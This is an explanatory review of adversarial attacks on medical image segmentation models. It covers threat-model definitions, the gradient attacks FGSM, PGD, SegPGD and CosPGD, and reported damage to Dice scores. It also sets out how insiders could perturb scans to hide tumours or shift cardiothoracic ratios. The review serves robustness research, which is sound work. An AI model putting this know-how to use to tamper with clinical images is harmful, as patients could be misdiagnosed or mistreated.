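# Adversarial attacks on medical image segmentation: what the attacker knows and what risk follows

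## Segmentation models and adversarial perturbations

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to which organ, tumour or other structure. Specialists have long done this by hand, and neural networks can now do it in seconds. An adversarial attack on such a network is a small, deliberate change to the scan that makes the network's outline wrong while the scan looks the same to a person. How much an attacker can achieve depends a good deal on what they know about the network, which may be everything or almost nothing.

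### From scan to mask

The network takes as input a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel of an X-ray or each voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) of a CT or MRI volume. It outputs a segmentation mask, which labels every pixel or voxel with the structure it belongs to. The network computes a probability for every possible label at each pixel or voxel, and the most probable label goes into the mask. *Adversarial Heart Attack* (Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues, 2021) uses chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels and six possible labels (heart, left and right lung, left and right clavicle, background), so each mask assigns one label to each of 262,144 pixels.

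The best-known network for the task is the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox presented in *U-Net* (2015). Its first half passes the image through layers of small filters, called convolutions, and repeatedly halves the resolution, so that each remaining position represents a wider patch of the scan. The second half restores the resolution in steps. At each step it also takes in a copy of the finer-grained results from the matching level of the first half, which lets it combine wide context with exact position. The original version had 23 convolutional layers and could be trained on very little data. For one task, the researchers had only 30 training images, which they supplemented with randomly stretched and bent copies.

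Attack results on U-Nets still matter because U-Nets remain competitive with newer designs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these newer designs: Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image directly, and variants of the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that a user steers with prompts. The survey reports that Transformers beat convolutional networks by a large margin. However, *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared competing designs on six 3D datasets under one hardware limit and found that well-configured U-Nets performed best overall. The paper ties this result to training from scratch on fairly small datasets, and it may not last, but it is the better evidence of the two because the comparison was controlled.

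Clinicians mostly want the mask so they can measure something. On a chest X-ray, they look at the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. To compute it in *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted the pixels in each row of the heart and lung masks, took the 95th percentile of each mask's row counts as its width, and divided the heart width by the lung width. A ratio above a threshold, usually between 0.45 and 0.55, suggests an enlarged heart. If the heart mask is 130 pixels wide and the lung mask 270, the ratio is 0.48; widening the heart mask by ten pixels raises it to 0.52.

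Tumours are usually measured by volume. *Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI*, for example, calculates volume before treatment and at each later scan by multiplying the number of voxels in the mask by the voxel size. Doctors use these measurements to judge whether a tumour is shrinking, and *The value of AI for assessing longitudinal brain metastases treatment response* reports that volumes gave steadier readings than single diameters.

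In radiotherapy, the mask is used to plan the treatment, because planning software needs the contours of the organs it has to spare. In *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy*, researchers recomputed the plans of 25 head and neck cancer patients using automatically drawn organ contours and left the target volumes unchanged. The average dose to those targets changed by less than 1 gray. Four radiation oncologists had rated the contours, and the average rating for every structure was better than "acceptable with corrections". The review *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* warns against taking such studies as proof that no automatic contour needs an expert's check. Whether a wrong mask harms a patient depends partly on that check.

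### Architecture, weights and training data

A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and connections. A paper can describe it in a page or two, and the U-Net's is public. The weights are the numbers, or parameters, that the network learns in training, and together with the architecture they completely determine its behaviour. The four U-Net variants that Wang and Xu tested in *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2024) had between 18 and 96 million parameters each. The training data are the scans, with masks drawn by experts, from which the network learns its weights.

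An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data may still not know the weights. Training a U-Net starts from random weights (Ronneberger and colleagues recommend drawing them from a bell curve whose spread depends on how many connections enter each unit) and then adjusts them gradually, so two runs of the same procedure generally produce different weights. The two networks can still be equally accurate. Bortsova and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture and procedure, on training sets of 100 images that had 77 in common, and both produced equally accurate masks for clean images. For an attacker, though, the difference in weights can matter very much, because the gradient depends on them.

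### Loss and gradient

Training needs a measure of error, and this is the loss: a single number that is large when the network's mask is far from the expert's and small when the two agree. A common choice is cross-entropy, which adds up over all pixels the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label:

L = −Σ log p(correct label)

A pixel adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model gave its correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if that probability was only 0.1. Other losses directly measure how much two masks overlap.

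The gradient gives, for each number that could be changed, the direction and rate at which the loss would move if that number rose slightly. In training, the image stays fixed and the procedure uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), where J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image and y the correct mask. The attacker can then see, for every pixel of the scan, whether to brighten or darken it to make the predicted mask worse.

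A toy network shows why computing the exact gradient requires the weights. Suppose the score for "heart" at some point in the image is a weighted sum of two pixels, 3x₁ − 2x₂. The score's slope for each pixel is that pixel's weight, 3 for the first and −2 for the second, so an attacker lowers the score by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. Someone who knew only the architecture ("a weighted sum of two pixels") would not know whether to darken or brighten either one. In a real network, the calculation runs backwards through all the layers and multiplies by each layer's weights in turn, so it also requires the weights. An attacker without them has to estimate the gradient using a substitute network or the target's outputs, or do without it.

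### IoU and Dice

Two scores measure how well a pair of masks agree, and both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area the masks share divided by the area they cover together. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For masks A and B:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|  Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If a predicted mask covers 80 pixels, the true mask covers 100 and they overlap in 70, then together they cover 80 + 100 − 70 = 110 pixels. The IoU is 70/110, or 0.64, and the Dice score is (2 × 70)/(80 + 100) = 140/180, or 0.78.

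Dice is higher than IoU whenever the overlap is partial, so comparing a Dice score from one paper with an IoU from another requires conversion. For a single pair of masks, Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but this formula does not hold exactly for averages. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.65 for its U-Net on clean images, which would convert to a Dice of 0.79, but the actual mean Dice was 0.76.

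Researchers prefer overlap measures such as Dice to pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly. Most of an ultrasound image is background, so a network can label nearly every pixel correctly while missing much of the nodule. In the same study, the stronger of the two attacks lowered Dice from 0.76 to 0.47 but pixel accuracy only from 0.95 to 0.92.

### Adversarial perturbations and the noise level

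An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input image, computed to make a network's output wrong. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes the altered image as x + δ and requires that the network's answer for it be wrong and that its distance from x stay below a bound ε. The first condition is clear for classification, because a label is either right or wrong. A segmentation mask, however, is nearly always wrong somewhere. Even on clean X-rays, the heart masks of Bortsova and colleagues reached a mean IoU of 0.87 with the experts' masks, where 1 is a perfect match. The success of an attack on segmentation is therefore a matter of degree, measured by overlap scores.

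An untargeted attack tries to make the mask wrong in any way, so the attacker raises the loss between the network's mask and the correct one. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong mask, so the attacker lowers the loss between the network's mask and the chosen one. The chosen mask need not be anatomically possible, and could even give the heart the outline of a playing-card symbol. An untargeted attack succeeds when the IoU with the correct mask is low, whereas a targeted attack needs a high IoU with the attacker's chosen mask. A targeted attack can fail by this measure and still make the segmentation inaccurate.

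The bound ε, or noise level, is the largest change allowed to any pixel. It can be interpreted only relative to the intensity scale, because some researchers rescale their images to run from −1 to 1 and others from 0 to 1. Dividing ε by the width of the scale makes the values comparable. For example, a noise level of 0.04 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is 2 wide, is 2% of the intensity range. On an 8-bit image, with brightness from 0 to 255, this is about 5 steps, often written 5/255.

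| Study | Largest change, as stated | Scale | Share of range | Steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bortsova and colleagues, lowest level | 0.01 | −1 to 1 | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| Same study, middle level | 0.04 | −1 to 1 | 2% | 5.1 |
| Same study, highest level | 0.16 | −1 to 1 | 8% | 20.4 |
| Wang and Xu | 0.009 | 0 to 1 | 0.9% | 2.3 |
| Dietrich and McShannon, speckle attack | 0.27 | 0 to 1 | 27% | 69 |
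| Same study, frequency attack | 0.09 | 0 to 1 | 9% | 23 |

Adjusted for scale, 0.04 is a little over twice as large as 0.009, although the raw numbers differ by a factor of more than four. Even at 0.009, the Dice score of the most accurate of Wang and Xu's four networks fell from 0.80 to 0.38.

The noise level is only a rough guide to what a person would notice. Dietrich and McShannon measured visual likeness with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Their speckle attack changed pixels by up to 0.27 and scored 0.94. Their frequency attack changed no pixel by more than about 0.09 but scored 0.82, presumably because it altered texture over much of the image, while the speckle gathered near the edge of the nodule. Visibility also depends on display settings. The X-rays in the 2021 study have 12-bit depth, or 4,096 grey levels, and 2% of that is about 82 levels.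 Bortsova and colleagues judged the visibility of their noise only at the default brightness and contrast, and they acknowledge that a doctor who changed those settings might see more of it.

### Ordinary noise and edited scans

Every scan contains noise, from the detector or from the physics of ultrasound, and it mostly does little harm to a segmentation network's output. An adversarial perturbation differs from noise more in how the changes are arranged than in how large they are. In the network of Bortsova and colleagues, each label depends on a patch of 184 by 184 pixels, or 33,856 in all. Suppose, as a gross simplification, that the score is a weighted sum of those pixels and that every weight has the same size, w. If every pixel changes by ε in its harmful direction, the effects add up to 33,856 × εw. If each changes by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the typical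 total is about 184 × εw. The arranged change therefore has 184 times the effect, although each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. This is the core of an early explanation by Goodfellow and co-workers. Dong and colleagues present it alongside a later explanation, that training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people do not notice, and an attacker can tamper with just the faint ones.

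Experiments support the difference, though some do so better than others. One defence that Dietrich and McShannon tried makes five copies of each image, adds random noise and slight blurs and shifts, and combines the five results. With this defence, Dice on clean images stayed at 0.76. Their speckle attack also draws its noise at random, but it uses up to 500 queries per clip to search for a version that degrades the segmentation, and it lowered Dice to 0.47. The comparison is loose because the defence used much weaker noise and averaged out its effects. The X-ray study allows a closer comparison, since the noise level was 0.04 in both cases. A perturbation computed on the attacked network itself, with a small heart symbol as the target, reduced the IoU between the heart mask and the correct outline to 0.34, but one computed in the same way on the other network of the pair left it at 0.84,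 close to the 0.87 for clean images.

An adversarial perturbation must leave the correct mask unchanged. Editing a scan is different, because painting a tumour into a CT volume, or removing one, changes what the image shows. If a network outlines the painted tumour, its output is correct for that image. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) states the condition on perturbations formally. The paper's network stands in for human observers who look for faint objects in CT images, and h(x) is what a human would report on seeing image x. When a perturbation δ must remain imperceptible, h(x + δ) has to equal h(x) while the network's answer changes. In practice, this condition is usually replaced by a cap on the noise level, because a computer can enforce a cap at every step, whereas consulting a radiologist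 each time is harder.

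## What an attacker may know about a model

In security research, a threat model is a full statement of what an attacker wants, what they know about the network, whether they can run it and how far they may alter an image. The noise level sets only the last of these, so two attacks with the same noise level can have very different threat models.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, their knowledge, their access to the model and their ability to change the image. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that covers all four. The current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

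NIST (2025) divides attackers' goals into disrupting a service, making a model give wrong outputs, and extracting private information. A wrong mask counts as a wrong output, whether or not the attacker chose it in advance. Model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model from its outputs, counts as extracting private information, although the attacker may want the copy only to help produce wrong masks later.

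Knowledge covers the model's architecture, weights and training data, while access means being able to send it images and see its outputs. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). They count as access only the queries an attacker makes before submitting the final altered image. An attacker without such access may still get an altered scan to the model, but has no feedback for improving it beforehand.

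An attacker's power to change the image involves more than how much noise they can add. Dong and colleagues describe one attack on segmentation models that changes about 1% of the pixels, and another, on ultrasound, that alters the parameters the machine uses to build the image rather than the pixels themselves. Both attackers rely on querying the model, so they have much the same knowledge and access, but they differ in what they can alter.

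An attacker's capabilities can vary independently of what they know about the model. Someone who downloads a published model has its weights, but may have no way to alter a scan in any hospital that uses it. A technician who runs a hospital's image archive may be able to alter every scan while knowing nothing about the network that segments them. Goals are also independent of knowledge. Bortsova and colleagues tried both targeted and untargeted attacks, with and without the weights. NIST lists query access and control over the input data as separate capabilities, and treats knowledge as a further dimension.

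### From full knowledge to no contact

The best-informed attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and an attack that uses both is called a white-box attack. This attacker can run a private copy of the model, compute the exact gradient for any image as often as they like, and check the mask the model produces for an altered image before using that image. They do not need the training data, because the gradient calculation does not use it.

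NIST is not quite consistent about what a white-box attacker knows. Its general definition includes knowledge of the training data, and it classes an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data as grey-box. But its chapter on white-box evasion attacks requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. The chapter's definition is the useful one for computing a perturbation.

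An attacker who has the architecture and some training data, but not the weights, is also grey-box in NIST's terms. They can train a surrogate model and compute its exact gradient, hoping that the target's is similar. How well the surrogate works depends on the data, which Suya and colleagues grade by quality and quantity. Quality is how much the attacker's data overlap with the target's in both images and labels. Because the comparison is between distributions, scans from the same scanner, with the same structures outlined under the same protocol, could overlap completely even if they came from different patients. Chest X-rays with outlined lungs but no outlined hearts would overlap only partially with the data behind a heart-segmentation model. Quantity is sufficient if the attacker can train a useful model, for instance one whose accuracy is within a few per cent of the target's.

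Other attackers know nothing about how the model works but can query it. If it returns probabilities, they can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. NIST calls such attacks score-based. In the toy network with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂, an attacker who does not know the two weights can raise the first pixel by 0.01, see the score rise by 0.03 and conclude that the slope is 3. On an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels, one gradient takes 262,144 queries with this method, plus one for the unaltered image. Later methods change many pixels at once, in random patterns, and need far fewer queries.

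If the model returns only a mask, the attack is decision-based in NIST's terms and hard-label in those of Suya and colleagues. Raising one pixel by 0.01 usually changes no labels, so the attacker learns almost nothing from it. Many hard-label attacks on classifiers therefore start with an image that already gets the wrong answer and gradually make it more like the original while keeping the answer wrong. A segmentation mask gives the attacker more information than a classifier's single label, because the attacker can measure progress by counting the pixels that have changed label or by computing the Dice score between the new mask and the one they want.

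The last kind of attacker has no contact with the model before the final image reaches it, a setting Dong and colleagues call "no-box". If the attacker knows the architecture and has similar data, they can train a surrogate. Otherwise, they can use a network released for another purpose or alter the image without a network. Suya and colleagues found only one successful attack that used no queries, data or pretrained model. It manipulated the frequencies in the image, meaning its coarse and fine patterns.

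| What the attacker has | Term in NIST | Term in Dong and colleagues | What the attacker can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | White-box, or grey-box if the training data are unknown | White-box | The target's exact gradient, and the mask for any altered image |
| Architecture and some training data, no queries | Grey-box | No-box | The exact gradient of a surrogate, which may or may not resemble the target's |
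| Queries that return probabilities | Black-box, score-based | Black-box | The loss for each image sent, and from differences an estimate of the gradient |
| Queries that return only a mask | Black-box, decision-based | No separate term | Which labels changed, and the overlap with the mask the attacker wants |
| No contact, and no knowledge of architecture or data | Black-box | No-box | The gradient of an unrelated public model, or a change that needs no gradient |

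An attacker can have several of these grades at once, so they do not fall in a single order. Someone with a good surrogate may also be able to query the target, and Suya and colleagues call attacks that use both "hybrid".

### The many meanings of "black-box"

Nearly everyone agrees that a black-box attacker lacks the model's weights, but definitions differ widely on what else the attacker knows or can do. In the heart-symbol study by Bortsova and colleagues, the black-box attacker makes no queries but has a surrogate model that shares the target's architecture and most of its training images. Dietrich and McShannon's attacker on thyroid ultrasound may query the model repeatedly. NIST defines a black-box evasion attack as one by an attacker with no prior knowledge of the architecture or training data, which excludes the attacker in the heart-symbol study.

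Bortsova and colleagues tested an attacker who had most of the target model's training set. They call this setting black-box, Dong and colleagues classify it as no-box in their survey, and it is grey-box by NIST's definitions. Dong and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that the surrogate and the target had no training images in common, so a reader who relied on the survey would think the study had tested an outsider.

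Earlier medical studies assumed an even better-informed attacker. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) reviewed black-box studies in medical image analysis and found that all of them had trained the surrogate and the target on the same data. They also point out that "black-box" can mean anything from no interaction with the model to unlimited querying.

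The term "grey-box" is also used inconsistently. NIST uses it for a range of partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Dong and colleagues use it for an attacker who has full access to the target while training a second network to produce perturbations, but needs none afterwards. By the usual definition, that attacker is white-box until the second network is trained. A paper's label is therefore of little use until the reader has checked whether the attacker had a surrogate, queries or neither, and what data any surrogate was trained on.

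### Which results carry over

"Black-box" can mean that the attacker sees all of a model's scores or only its predicted label, and this difference can greatly change the success rate. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks that see all the scores almost always succeed. NIST writes that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. These statements can both be true because they concern different attackers. Both concern classifiers, and the gap between seeing scores and seeing only labels may be narrower for segmentation, where a mask without scores is already quite informative.

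An attacker who has surrogate models can need far fewer queries. In one experiment by Suya and colleagues, an attack that used only queries needed an average of 2,317. When the attacker also had four surrogate models, the average fell to 117. The attacker first tried perturbations computed on the surrogates, then queried the target only for the images on which these failed. Both versions succeeded on every image. A more elaborate attack that needed 1,242 queries had previously looked like an advance over the query-only attack, but only the more elaborate attack had used surrogates. Suya and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare attacks only within the same threat model.

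Some results still carry over from one threat model to another. An attacker who succeeds with masks alone would also succeed if the model returned probabilities, because they could ignore the probabilities. The same holds for any attacker who has the same resources and more. Failure should carry over from a better-informed attacker to a worse-informed one, but only if the attack makes good use of what the attacker knows. An attack may fail only because its method is poor. For example, Suya and colleagues built an attack for classifiers that return the top label with its probability, and an existing attack that ignored the probability mostly did better.

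The attacker's computing effort also matters, and threat models often leave it out. When Suya and colleagues ran one targeted transfer attack for more than the usual number of steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The extra steps ran on the attacker's own computer and gave the attacker no new information about the target.

Neither rule applies between an attacker who has a surrogate but no queries and one who has queries but no surrogate, because each has something the other lacks. The surrogate gives an exact gradient for a different network, while queries give a rough gradient for the target itself. Bortsova and colleagues' failure to force a heart symbol without the weights is therefore not direct evidence about attackers who can query. There is little other evidence. In Dong and colleagues' table of medical attacks, 14 works attack segmentation models. Eleven of these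 include a white-box attack, three include an attack without contact (two works did both), and only two use queries.

### Four hard cases

Real attackers do not always fit one category. A radiographer, for example, may be able to run a hospital's segmentation software without having access to the model's weights. If the screen shows only contours, they get masks without probabilities, which makes them a decision-based attacker. If the software accepts images only from the scanner, they can query it with ordinary scans but cannot test a perturbation. Even if they can load altered scans, 10,000 queries would take 83 hours if each scan takes 30 seconds to load and process by hand, and somebody may notice. But the radiographer may learn from the product's documentation that the network is a U-Net trained on a public dataset. With that knowledge, they can train a surrogate and are no longer a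 black-box attacker by NIST's definition.

An engineer who works on the model at the vendor has the weights, the architecture and probably the training data, so they are a white-box attacker under any definition. But they may be unable to alter a hospital's scans, and would then need somebody else to apply the perturbations they compute. If they leave and the company retrains the network, their old copy becomes a surrogate, though an unusually good one, since it has the same architecture and learned from much the same data. If they trained a perturbation-producing network before leaving and the hospital still runs the old version of the model, they fit Dong and colleagues' odd definition of grey-box exactly.

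A stranger is harder to classify if they have the public model from which a company made its private one by fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the company trained the public weights further on its own scans. The stranger has white-box access to the public model but lacks the private model's final weights. Suya and colleagues would classify the stranger by how closely the public model's training data resemble the private model's, and would count the stranger's own data as zero. This leaves out the fact that the private model started from the weights the stranger holds. If the company left some layers unchanged during fine-tuning, the stranger has exact copies of those layers.

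The best evidence on this case comes from Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, who tested classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides. Attacks could transfer far better when the surrogate and the target had both started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, than when both had started from random weights. This was true even when their architectures differed. The attacks were considerably weaker when the two networks had been trained on different medical data. An outsider with the public model and a stock of similar scans is therefore much better placed than one with only the public model, who may not have a network that outputs the right labels. It would be a mistake to treat either attacker as knowing nothing, even though neither has white-box access.

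Finally, a hospital may hold a copy of the model that it cannot read. Suya and colleagues discuss a model encrypted in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs the model without revealing its parameters to the machine's owner. They class this as unlimited query access, possibly with complete probabilities. The hospital's staff cannot compute an exact gradient, even though the weights are stored on their premises. NIST would call both this case and the radiographer's black-box, but the staff are much better placed, since a script can send queries continuously and no outside service can cap the number. If the software decrypts the weights into ordinary memory instead of inside the enclave, an administrator may be able to copy them and mount a white-box attack.

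## Attacks computed with the model's weights

White-box attacks use the model's exact gradient to compute a perturbation. They differ mainly in how many steps they take and which parts of the mask they concentrate on.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes the image only once. The attacker runs the scan through the network, measures the loss against the correct mask and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. They keep only the sign of each gradient value and move every pixel by the full noise level ε in that direction:

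x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The attack brightens pixels with a positive gradient and darkens those with a negative gradient, in both cases by ε. The size of the gradient does not matter because the noise level limits each pixel separately, so changing a pixel with little influence does not reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

In the targeted version, the attacker measures the loss against a chosen mask, y*, and moves the pixels the other way, so that this loss falls:

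x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y*))

*Non-Local Context Encoder* (2019) describes the same change for classifiers, where the attacker lowers the loss for a target category instead of raising it for the original one.

An attacker may not have an expert's mask for a new scan, but an untargeted attack can use the model's own mask for the clean image instead. If the model is accurate, that mask is close to the expert's. Balli and colleagues did the same with labels, using their model's predictions on the clean images. A targeted attack doesn't need the expert's mask, because it uses the mask the attacker wants the model to produce.

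### Why small changes add up

An invented example shows how a barely visible change can alter a label. Suppose that the score for "heart" at one point of the mask is a weighted sum of 40,000 inputs (a patch of 200 by 200 pixels), and that the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001. Changing one input by 0.04 typically moves the score by 0.00004, which is negligible. But if the attacker shifts every input by 0.04 in the direction of its weight's sign, every contribution is positive and the score rises by

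40,000 × 0.001 × 0.04 = 1.6

Shifting every input the opposite way lowers the score by 1.6. If the only labels are heart and background, and the score is the log-odds of heart, a score of 0.8 means a 0.69 probability of heart. The attack lowers the score to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31, which changes the label to background.

The effect is proportional to the number of inputs. With 160,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the same change per pixel would move the score by 6.4.

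Real networks behave somewhat like weighted sums, but only over short distances. The main weakness of FGSM is that the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that was harmful at the start may not stay harmful all the way to the noise level.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The attacker usually starts by adding random noise within the noise level to the clean image, and then repeats this update:

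xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection that gives the method its name. The projection moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original brightness back to the nearest permitted value, and it keeps all pixels within the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker again uses the chosen mask and subtracts the step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y*)))

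*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used a noise level of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a step size of 0.01. Without the random start, a pixel with brightness 0.500 whose gradient stays positive would move to 0.510, 0.520, 0.530 and then 0.531, where the projection would hold it. If the gradient later turned negative, the pixel would move back down.

The attacker also chooses the loss, which need not be the one used in training. Wang and Xu trained their four networks on a combination of Dice loss and focal loss. FGSM with this combination lowered the Dice score of their most accurate network to 0.47, while FGSM with plain cross-entropy lowered it to 0.38. Cross-entropy was the most damaging choice for all four networks. One possible reason is that focal loss gives very little weight to pixels that the network labels correctly and confidently, which are the ones an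 attacker most needs to change.

### Why segmentation is harder to attack

An attacker who wants to make a whole mask wrong has to change every pixel's label, often hundreds of thousands of them, whereas fooling a classifier requires changing only one label. These label changes can conflict, since brightening a pixel may help to change the label at one point of the mask while making the label at a neighbouring point harder to change.

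PGD tries to raise the total loss over all pixels, usually cross-entropy, so much of its effort can go to pixels that the network already labels wrongly. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.01 at one such pixel. Lowering that probability to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the loss but doesn't change the mask. At another pixel, lowering the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the label wrong but adds only 0.4 to the loss. According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), early attacks of this kind created the mistaken belief that segmentation models were inherently more robust than classifiers.

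SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, splits the loss into one part for correctly labelled pixels and one for wrongly labelled pixels, and weights them differently:

J = (1 − λ)/N · Σ L(correct pixels) + λ/N · Σ L(wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/2T

N is the number of pixels, t the current step and T the total number of steps. In an attack of 100 steps, λ is 0 at the first step, so only the correctly labelled pixels count. At step 51, λ is 0.25, and correctly labelled pixels count three times as much as mislabelled ones. By the last step the two weights are nearly equal. Gu and colleagues increase λ because mislabelled pixels can become correct again if the attack ignores them.

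A pixel's weight in SegPGD jumps when its predicted label changes, which can make the gradient's direction fluctuate from step to step. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces the jump with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the network's probabilities at that pixel and the correct label, written as a list with 1 for that label and 0 for the others. With two labels, the weight is 0.99 if the correct label has a probability of 0.9, 0.71 if it has 0.5 and 0.11 if it has 0.1. For a targeted attack, the weight is 1 minus the similarity to the target label, so the pixels furthest from the target count most.

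Agnihotri and colleagues compared the three attacks on DeepLabV3, a network for segmenting everyday photographs, at a noise level of about 8/255. After 100 steps, PGD had reduced the mean IoU to 0.07, SegPGD to 0.03 and CosPGD to almost 0. The result also depends on the implementation. Gu and colleagues' version of PGD reduced the mean IoU of a network of the same design to 0.03 at about the same noise level. TsallisPGD, developed by Matyasko and colleagues, changes which confidence levels it concentrates on as it runs. On three sets of photographs, it had the best average rank among six attacks that each took 300 steps.

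Testing with too few attack steps can even put models in the wrong order of robustness. Agnihotri and colleagues found that PSPNet, another network for photographs, looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD but less robust after five or more.

### White-box attacks on medical images

*Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) compared how well several designs of medical segmentation model withstood adversarial attacks. In *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) showed that an attacker with the weights could choose which wrong mask the model produced. They attacked two U-Nets, one that outlined the optic disc in photographs of the eye and one that outlined skin lesions. For each of 1,000 attacks, they picked the target mask at random from those of other images in the same dataset, so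 the false outline was always plausible.

The adaptive segmentation mask attack raises the network's output for the target label only at pixels that do not yet match the target. It also takes larger steps as the match improves, because fewer pixels then contribute to the gradient. A simpler version that used all the pixels at every step reached a mean IoU with the target of 0.47 for the optic disc and 0.43 for skin lesions. Restricting the gradient to unmatched pixels raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.89. Adding the variable step size raised the optic disc figure to 0.97 and left the skin lesion figure at 0.89.

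The attack in these results has no fixed noise level. It tries to keep the total change small but does not limit the change to individual pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.17 for the eye photographs and 0.16 for the skin images, which is more than 40 steps out of 255. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the perturbations as mostly invisible, which is possible if few pixels changed that much, but the attack could still change individual pixels more than PGD at 8/255 can. The lack of a fixed noise level may also explain why the attack could ignore pixels that already matched, since the same rule worked poorly for Gu and colleagues under a fixed level.

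In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) tested attacks on CT and MRI volumes rather than flat images. They used the ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of organ and tumour datasets, and adapted AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on classifiers, for segmentation. They counted an attack as successful if the Dice score fell below half the model's average on clean scans for that task.

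The two strongest of the four attacks were versions of AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size. Daza and colleagues compared one of them with ordinary PGD on their own network, trained without any defence, and plotted the Dice score against the noise level. The area under this curve, averaged over the ten tasks, was 0.48 for PGD and 0.30 for AutoPGD. Both attacks used the same weights and noise levels, so the difference came entirely from the method. Daza and colleagues conclude that earlier medical studies had probably underestimated the problem. They also attacked nnU-Net, the self-configuring U-Net that had won the Decathlon. In the liver scan they show, the tumour disappeared from the predicted mask at a noise level of 8/255, but a single example does not establish how often this happens.

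More recent work covers models that take a written prompt as well as an image. Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, fine-tuned one such model, CLIPSeg, on heart ultrasounds, endoscopic images of polyps and photographs of skin lesions. They then altered the images, but not the prompts, with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD. The table gives the Dice scores at their two lowest noise levels, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1.

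| Images | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart ultrasound | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Polyps | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Skin lesions | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

On heart ultrasound, PGD at 0.01 nearly halved the Dice score. In the other two rows, PGD did less damage at 0.03 than at 0.01. Any perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.03, so a well-run attack cannot become weaker when the noise level rises. On skin lesions, PGD was also weaker than single-step FGSM. The attack was probably poorly tuned for these images, and the model is likely more vulnerable than the table suggests.

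Budathoki and Dhakal conclude that greyscale images are more vulnerable than colour ones, and suggest that an attack on one colour channel leaves the other two intact. But FGSM and PGD normally change all three channels at once. The greyscale heart images and the colour polyp images also both lost 0.14 under FGSM at 0.01, so the apparent advantage of colour comes mainly from the less reliable PGD results.

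They also looked for, but did not find, a universal perturbation, a single pattern that would work on every image. Changing the prompt may not protect a model. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that attacks on non-medical images can make SAM3, a version of the Segment Anything Model, produce wrong masks with point, box and text prompts.

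### A worst case, not a forecast

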